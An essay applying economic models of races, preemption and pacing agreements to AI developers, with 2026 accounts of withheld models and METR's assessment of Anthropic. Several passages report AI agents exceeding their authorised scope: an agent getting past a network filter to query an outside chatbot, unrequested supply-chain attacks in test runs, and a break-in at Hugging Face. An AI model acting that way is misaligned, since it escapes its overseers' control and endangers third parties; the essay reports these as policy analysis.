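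Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises two firms' payoffs. But they also found that if moving first gains a firm little, both can wait and adopt the technology late. AI developers might wait in the same way if a rival could respond to any release within days.

A leader may also be able to wait if nobody can overtake it. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can shut out rivals if the firm behind cannot leapfrog the leader. An AI developer can seldom be sure that it won't be leapfrogged, because a rival may discover a better training method.

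### The value of waiting

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000; journal version 2002) models two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start research towards the same patent. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably, and a firm cannot recover the cost once it has paid. Waiting is therefore valuable, because it may save a firm from paying to pursue a patent that turns out to be worth little.

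If the patent's value has no upward trend, a firm without a rival should start when that value reaches

[b/(b − 1)] × K(r + h)/h

Here K is the cost, r the discount rate and h the yearly rate at which research succeeds. The second part of the formula is the value at which the project breaks even. The first part is a mark-up for giving up the option to wait. The number b is above 1 and falls toward 1 as uncertainty grows, which raises the mark-up.

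For example, let K be 10, r 0.1 and h 0.2, so that research takes five years on average. The project breaks even at a patent value of 15. The table applies Weeds's formulas to two levels of uncertainty:

| Patent value at which research starts | Volatility of 32% a year | Volatility of 80% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A firm without a rival | 30 | 75 |
| First of two rivals | 17 | 125 |
| Second of two rivals | 37.5 | 125 |

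At the lower volatility, each firm tries to preempt the other, so the first one starts when the project barely breaks even. At the higher volatility, both rivals wait longer than a single firm would. Each knows that starting would set off a race, because its rival would then risk losing the patent by waiting. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away. An early start by one firm is also an equilibrium at the higher volatility, but both firms earn more by waiting.

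Weeds found that joint waiting becomes more likely as uncertainty grows and less likely as research succeeds faster. AI developers face both great uncertainty and fast progress, so the model gives no clear prediction for them. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, found that preemption can eliminate the value of waiting.

The firms Weeds describes decide when to start research, whereas a developer with a finished model has already paid for its research. But a release, like starting research, is hard to undo, since rivals can study a public model and nobody can recall open weights. A developer that is unsure how regulators or customers will react therefore has a reason to wait regardless of its rivals. The delay becomes strategic if the developer waits to avoid provoking rivals to speed up.

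### Wars of attrition

Suppose two developers have finished models, and the first to release will face months of questions from regulators while the second benefits from the answers. Waiting costs each developer 1 unit a week in lost sales, and going second saves it 10 units. If each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing in any given week, the other does equally well on average by releasing or waiting, because another week costs 1 unit and brings a one-in-ten chance of saving 10. On average, about five weeks pass before one of them releases its model.

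If stopping development would hurt a developer, two rivals may also keep a dangerous race going, each hoping that the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, found such a war of attrition between firms that would both prefer to stop.

### Keeping a finished model in-house

A developer that holds back a finished model can still use it for its own research and so extend its lead. Suppose a new model makes AI research 50 per cent faster. If the developer sells it and a rival uses it too, both make nine months of ordinary progress in six months. If the developer keeps the model to itself, it makes nine months of progress while its rival makes six, so its lead grows by three months. The lead may grow further because chips that would have served customers are free for research.

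Holding the model back costs the developer six months of sales. A developer that expects to profit mainly from ordinary revenue would probably release the model, while one that expects the gains to go to whoever automates AI research first might not. Holding back is most attractive when the model is very useful for research, rivals would learn a lot from its release, and no competitor is about to release something equally good.

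This kind of delay can look like caution to outsiders. It protects the public from customers misusing the model, but it doesn't remove the danger from a model running inside the company, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### When two firms can slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh's second paper of 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models the pace of development. Two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, meaning the state of safety research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed s between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

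The risk of disaster depends on the more capable firm. It is zero while that firm's capability is level with or behind safety, and positive once capability is ahead. After a pause begins, the risk continues until safety catches up. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a lower rate β when its rival's capability does. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

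Pacing here means that both firms develop at speed s, level with safety, so that there is no risk. Racing raises their profits faster, by an extra (1 − s)(α − β) a year, but exposes them to a hazard λ, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes. For example, let α be 0.6, β 0.4 and s 0.5, and let λ be the same at any distance ahead of safety. If the firms base their choices only on their current positions, the model gives three ranges:

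| Hazard λ | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − s)(α − β) = 0.1 | Racing, but no lasting pacing |
| From 0.1 to (1 − s)α = 0.3 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.3 | Pacing, but no constant racing |

In the lowest range, the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger. In the middle range, both firms would be better off if they both paced. With a hazard of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.5, pacing is worth 2.5 times current annual profit and racing only 2.0 times. But if the firms are level and only one slows down, the other still pushes capability ahead of safety. The slower firm loses profit and is in just as much danger, so each firm will pace only if it expects the other to. In the highest range, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does, because the leader's own capability determines the risk.

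If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, then in equilibrium the follower races until it catches up, while the leader eventually slows down or pauses and so gives up its lead. Someone who shares Sacks's view that every month of the American lead over China matters would find this hard to accept. Pacing also has to begin before capability is too far ahead of safety. Otherwise the leader prefers to race forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

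The threat of racing forever after a breach can also sustain pacing, as in Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works whenever each firm earns at least as much from joint pacing as from joint racing at every point. The threat is credible because a firm gains nothing by slowing down alone once the other is racing.

However, cooperation between the firms is not always safe. For some hazards in the middle range, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing ahead of safety. Both can earn more this way than by pacing if they value future profits enough.

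In the model, sabotaging safety research can also hurt the saboteur in a way that the earlier break-even condition leaves out. Suppose that the hazard is 0.12, just high enough for pacing, and an attack on safety research lowers s from 0.5 to 0.3. The lower cutoff rises from 0.10 to 0.14, so the firms can no longer sustain pacing, and the saboteur loses its own chance of an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing, but they do not study sabotage.

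### How long a breach can stay hidden

In another version of the model, rivals can see a new capability only some time after its developer has it internally, a delay called the deployment lag. A cheating firm can race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it builds.

Pacing fails below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, and survives any lag at or above the upper cutoff. Between the two, it holds only up to a maximum lag. With the numbers above, the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a maximum of about 19 months for a hazard of 0.2 and about three months for a hazard of 0.12. Outside evaluators who report on internal models could shorten the lag.

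In this version, a hidden model neither earns money nor creates danger until it is deployed. In reality, a developer could use it to speed up further research, which would make cheating more attractive, and it could cause an accident before anyone outside knew it existed.

A simplified illustration, which is not the model in either paper, shows why the lag matters. Suppose that cheating earns a developer an extra profit of g a year until its rival notices, after a lag of L years. Pacing then collapses and the cheater loses m a year forever. With a discount rate of r, the gain is worth g(1 − e^(−rL))/r today, and the loss is worth me^(−rL)/r. Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the loss, so pacing holds if

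e^(rL) − 1 ≤ m/g

With r at 0.5 and m/g at 0.1, the lag must be under about ten weeks. The limit changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Discount rate r | Ratio m/g | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 weeks |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 2 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1 | 17 months |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 months |

A discount rate of 0.5 is far above normal interest rates, but it might suit a developer that expects the race to end in about two years, since later losses would hardly matter to it. The loss m must also be the cheater's net loss. If the lead it gained in secret is worth more than the cooperation it destroyed, m is negative and pacing fails at any lag.

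### When stopping is permanent

Developers' statements suggest that they would like to slow down together. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh recall in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

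In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Here the danger comes from developing new capability, so it ends once both firms have stopped. They keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, the race always ends by the point where neither firm would benefit from continuing even if its rival stopped. Either firm can stop there, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. The firms still go at least as far as a monopolist would.

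Suppose that each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 a year from its own progress and shrinks at 0.25 from its rival's. The hazard starts at 0.05 a year and grows continuously at a rate of 0.5. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, both stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, after about 4.6 years. By then, there is a 59 per cent chance that the disaster has already happened. If they could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop after about 3.2 years, with a 33 per cent chance of disaster.

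When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues to create danger. If the hazard is constant and the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms may still stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years, but they assume a very high hazard of 1 a year and a discount rate of only 0.1. With a hazard of 0.55 and a discount rate of 0.5, the threshold is about 14 months.

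Faster news leads to the war of attrition. Each firm wants to stop second, because the firm that does can advance a little further before it learns that its rival has stopped. This advantage is small when the delay is short. In the same example, with an average delay of a month, it is worth about as much as each firm loses from one more month of joint racing. The firms therefore don't hold out for long, and as the delay gets shorter, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

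Faster news can also make stopping harder when the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops. If a firm is too likely to be of this type, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, the firms may be able to stop at the same moment. But each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting when news arrives quickly.

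In their example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 per cent. Stopping together is possible if the average delay is three years, but not if it is one year. If the average delay is below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough. An 8 per cent chance is enough only because the hazard is so high that a firm has little to lose by stopping.

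### Where the assumptions may fail

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument that firms stop by a certain point extends to any number of firms, as long as each immediately sees the others stop. Fudenberg and Tirole's result that preemption equalises payoffs does not hold in general for larger groups. An agreement between several developers also has more ways to fail. If each has a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 81 per cent for two developers and 59 per cent for five.

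Punishment may also be less credible than the models assume. After a breach, both firms may prefer to negotiate a new agreement rather than race forever, and a developer that expects this is less deterred from cheating. In the simplified illustration, if the cheater suffers the loss for only one year, the longest tolerable lag falls from ten weeks to four. Permanent stopping is also a strong assumption, since a company can easily restart a training run. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could support an earlier stop or prolong the race.

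Both papers assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it. If one developer in the earlier pacing example believes the hazard is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.05, the second will want to race, because its estimate is below the cutoff of 0.1. It can therefore prevent an agreement, even if its estimate is wrong. Evidence that changes its mind might do more for pacing than faster detection of cheating, which cannot help while its estimate is below the cutoff.

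Greater danger does not always encourage restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, if the risk continues after development stops, a firm's decision to stop depends on how much further development would add to that risk. A higher background risk can make firms race for longer, because firms that already expect a disaster have little future profit to protect.

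## Releases that developers delayed or restricted

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held back a model or some of its capabilities, and each gave safety as a reason. A developer that only wanted to extend its lead would probably say the same, so outsiders have to look at how the company used the model in the meantime, when it released the model, and whether anyone else confirmed the danger.

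### Telling caution from strategy

A developer that withholds a model but keeps using it internally can still extend its lead. How much this internal use reveals about the developer's motives depends on the danger it describes. If it fears that customers would use the model to break into computers, letting its own staff use the model is consistent with that fear. But if it fears that the model itself will exceed its instructions, the danger also exists inside the company, and using the model as usual would undermine the stated reason for withholding it.

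A developer that delays a model out of caution should release it when its safeguards are ready, whereas one that delays for strategic reasons has less reason to wait once a rival offers something as good. A release soon after a rival's launch is therefore evidence of strategic delay, but weak evidence, because launches are frequent. If rivals launched notable models at random, once every two weeks on average, about 39 per cent of a developer's own launches would come within a week after a rival's by chance.

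Even if tests by an outside body show that the danger is real, the developer may have delayed the release for another reason and used the danger as an excuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected technology and security companies could use it to repair their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A week later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security professionals.

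The UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed much of the danger in tests that month. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos, which is consistent with a fear that outsiders would misuse it. The shortage of computing power that Fortune pointed to may also have contributed to the restriction. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for Mythos Preview. Fable 5.1 cost $10 in the autumn, and Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, reports a further cut to $8 in November. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but the fall suggests that models of this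 class had become much cheaper to serve to the public.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. US government directives later forced the company to pull Fable and Mythos models that preceded Fable 5.2, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*.

Since November, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which the company had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block most cybersecurity tasks. Eight months after the first announcement, Anthropic was still mainly restricting the kind of skills it had first called dangerous. A developer trying to protect its lead would have more reason to withhold skills that help with AI research.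 Anthropic did limit some of those in Fable 5.2, so a strategic motive is more plausible for that decision than for its handling of Mythos Preview.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes two more pauses that month. It stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Unlike a strategic delay, which would have gained OpenAI time, these pauses set back its own research.

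OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full abilities. OpenAI had been discussing Astra publicly for weeks, and a launch on this scale takes far longer than two days to prepare, so the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

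On 28 September, The Next Web reported outside confirmation from the AI Security Institute, which had tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, tampering with software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. The result supports OpenAI's decision to restrict these abilities, but it also suggests that the model could be dangerous when OpenAI's own staff use it.

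By November OpenAI had a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, which a Business Today headline described as able to find and exploit security flaws. Restricting such abilities in the ordinary version also benefits OpenAI commercially if it can charge vetted customers more for them.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models.

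The danger here came from the model itself, so the internal pause is strong evidence against strategic delay. A company that wanted to keep a better model for its own research would not stop using it. But this evidence applies only to the period of the pause, and OpenAI had said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

No outside tester appears to have published results for GPT-6.1. The British tests of Astra found a similar fault in the previous version, which makes OpenAI's account plausible. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved it even without concern for the public.

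After OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. GPT-6 Astra was still OpenAI's most advanced available model when the company reached its agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, so OpenAI had apparently still not released GPT-6.1.

### Meta's Muse model

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves.

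Poor performance is another possible explanation. The New York Times had reported in March that Meta was delaying an earlier model, code-named Avocado, because it did worse than competitors' models in internal tests. Strategic delay seems less likely, because rivals had released Astra and Fable 5.1 earlier in September. By early December neither Meta nor an outside tester appears to have published evidence that would settle the question.

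### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders knew that these models existed, but Anthropic also had models that it had not announced. METR gained access to data about them for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, saw internal test scores and data on computing power, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

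METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It put roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration down to the use of AI in research, with considerable uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate depends on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
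|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including new unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier published figure, without those models | 1.7 times |
| The index under alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from models the public could not see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

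METR refers to the three recent unreleased models as Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. If Fable 5.2 was one of them, its release on 9 November came at most about four months after its training ended. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's report that selected parties had used Fable 5.2 before its release.

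Such a lag matters more when progress is faster. At 1.9 times the old pace, a developer that keeps a model internal for three months is ahead of what the public can see by nearly six months of progress at the old rate. In one of the pacing examples above, two firms could keep an agreement to slow down only if the lag was three months or less.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable unreleased model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. Even a much smaller gain would be worth keeping from a rival. But a developer also needs time after training to test a model and build its safeguards, so the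 gap before release does not prove strategic delay.

Anthropic's public statements also lagged behind its private estimates. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

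The difference matters for safety rules as well as competition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have known this at the time.

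Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Commercial and safety concerns both support the redactions, as they do the limits on Fable.

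METR's team also disagreed about what the evidence meant. The doubling could be an overestimate because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be an underestimate if automation is still speeding up.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

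The argument for this clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 100 attackers a year. If a rival released an unfiltered model and 90 of them switched to it, the filter would stop only ten, but it would still mistakenly refuse as many requests from legitimate customers as before.

One careless developer could lower standards at every company with such a clause, though not to that developer's own level if the companies keep their promise to stay more protective. The argument for the clause also applies only to misuse, because a rival's equally dangerous model does not reduce the risk that OpenAI's model escapes its control. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly invoked the clause by early December 2026. If it does, a release soon after a rival's launch could be an application of its written policy as well as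 a competitive response.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model offers some support for this change, since it finds that a pause by the follower alone makes nobody safer. But if two developers were level and both followed Anthropic's new rule, neither would pause, however great the danger. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and outsiders who cannot see the internal models have no good way to check. Under this weaker commitment, Anthropic still postponed its next flagship model's main training on 30 November.

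In an older promise, the "Assist Clause" of its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026) objects in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter gives no measurable test of which projects qualify or how close they must be. Without such a test, a rival would be unwise to base its plans on the clause.

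### The calls to slow down

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other developers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. The Indian Express also lists Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among the supporters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call.

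Sceptics suspect that a slowdown would mainly benefit the leading companies. It could keep their competitors behind and spare them some of the cost of ever larger training runs. It could also reassure investors, and KSL notes that Anthropic was preparing what might be the largest stock market listing ever. METR's report then gave sceptics another reason for suspicion, because it showed Anthropic's progress accelerating while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.

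The acceleration does not show that Amodei was insincere. Brinsa points out that Amodei had named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. A developer that slows down alone may also be overtaken by a less careful one. METR compared a whole year with the period before it, so its estimate cannot show whether Anthropic changed course after 12 September.

Whether a slowdown helps the leading developer depends on its form. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both halve their speed, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead lasts twice as long. If both agree not to go beyond the leader's present level, the follower catches up in six months. The common limits that Pachocki proposed in November are closer to the second arrangement, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to protect OpenAI's lead. This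 argument holds only if the limits apply to internal models as well as releases.

### Competition law and agreed delay

American competition law generally leaves a company free to delay its own model. Agreeing with competitors to slow development is riskier, because it could look like an agreement that restrains trade, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits.

Felstead explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits for competition with the harm. A joint pause could be a hard case even if it made AI safer, because lawyers could easily present it as a restriction on output, one of the classic practices the Act was meant to prevent. The Assist Clause raises a similar problem, because OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without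 the rival's consent.

Potential damages add to the risk, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses under American antitrust law. For qualifying joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit damages to the actual loss and ensures that courts apply the rule of reason. The Act might protect two developers that test each other's models, but it would not protect an agreement to pause, because it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output.

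Felstead thinks most safety cooperation might well survive in court, but uncertainty alone can deter companies from trying it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead suggests updating and restoring them, and changing the law to allow temporary, reviewable limits on output in response to a specific danger. In the meantime, developers could ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a proposed agreement, in which it gives its view of how the law applies.

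The authorities have good reason to be wary of a pause, since leading developers could use it to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. They would have less to fear from a pause that lets trailing developers catch up, expires on a fixed date and requires an independent body to confirm the danger.

Even a public invitation to a rival can lead to legal action. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investment analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. Developers face less legal risk when they ask the government to impose a limit, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition. A legal limit would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

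## How visible progress and published research change the incentives

Developers can only keep an agreement to slow down if they can tell whether their rivals are keeping it too. This depends on observability, or how well they can see one another's capability, safety work and conduct. But a developer that learns its rival is close behind may cut corners to stay ahead, and knowing who is leading also lets a developer identify which rival to attack. Published research also has mixed effects, because a safety paper can make every developer's models less dangerous while helping some developers catch up.

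### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues modeled an AI race in which teams trade safety for speed, and solved the model under different assumptions about what the teams know. To their surprise, the race was usually more dangerous when the teams knew more.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower could win with a level just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. Cutting corners therefore pays for the follower if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s. To remove the temptation, the leader has to lower its own safety to

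s = Δ/e

With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. A leader ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take greater risks. A very unsafe winner is then possible only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner is unsafe whenever the top two teams are close. As capabilities vary more widely, the top two teams are less likely to be close, but the chance that all the teams are weak falls even faster. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams. The highest possible capability, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on precautions.

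| Chance of disaster (per cent) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone's is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, μ = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Full enmity, μ = 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Full enmity, μ = 4 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| Enmity of 0.5, μ = 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but in the last row more knowledge is not always worse. With less enmity, a smaller lead is enough for complete safety, so safety can improve when a weak team learns that it is far behind.

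In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. This is much less true in 2026. Developers can compare their unreleased models with their rivals' public ones, so they know their own capability well and their rivals' less well.

### When luck also decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the slightest advantage always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. In their model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, and state 1 wins with probability

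1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m sets how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10 and more than 99 per cent if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which m is infinite. The two models otherwise make much the same assumptions. Both states draw their capability from the same range, choose their safety level once, and suffer equally from a disaster.

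In most cases, a more decisive race is more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether disclosure helps. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public raises the risk if decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and lowers it below that. At that threshold, a state with a lead of 0.1 has about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

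Disclosing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are close have a reason to cut corners, while states that learn they are far apart have less reason to. The first effect weakens quickly as luck matters more, because even close rivals then gain little by cutting corners. If capabilities remain secret, a weak state doesn't know whether it is far behind, so it keeps gambling on an unsafe project in the hope that its rival is weak too.

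It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), suggested that the race would be more decisive if progress came mainly from using more computing power with known methods, and less so if researchers still had to find the right method. Publishing capabilities should do less harm when developers compete for ordinary revenue than when they believe a few weeks' lead could decide who builds superintelligence first. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the technology nears completion, which is also when a pacing agreement would depend most on rivals seeing each other's progress.

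In another version of the model, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. This version fits AI better, because a model can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, even if its developer hasn't won the race. States invest less in safety in this version because part of the benefit goes to the rival if the rival wins. When no state knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both states' safety counts equally, each state's safety is 55 per cent of its level in the previous version, unless that level was the maximum.

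In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of states, the benefits of revealing a large gap depend on the laggard. A laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. Between bitter rivals, however, a larger gap can increase the danger, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their review of earlier models.

### Boasts and surprises in earlier races

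Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with weapons and space programmes. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged this belief with boasts they did not back up. The United States rapidly built up its own missiles, and by the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible figures might have prevented this race. In the space race, however, the United States sped up its programme after the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead. It launched its own satellite four months later.

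These examples illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model, and nobody can measure how decisive the races were. The main danger of the missile race came from having more missiles, not from building them carelessly.

AI developers are similarly tempted to exaggerate their progress. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2008) found that a leading firm may reveal its progress, even though this helps its rival, because doing so signals its commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to give up. But if the rival is determined to continue, an impressive announcement may only make it work faster. A developer that fears sabotage is instead tempted to understate its progress. Rivals therefore have good reason to distrust what developers announce about themselves.

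### Telling saboteurs whom to attack

In Gürtler and Münster's three-player contest, a player who enters the last round one step ahead is certain to lose, because both rivals push it back. If instead nobody knows who is ahead and each player picks a target at random, the leader wins about 63 per cent of the time. *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) concluded that an organiser may do better to keep interim results secret when contestants can sabotage one another, because contestants who expect the leader to be sabotaged have less reason to get ahead.

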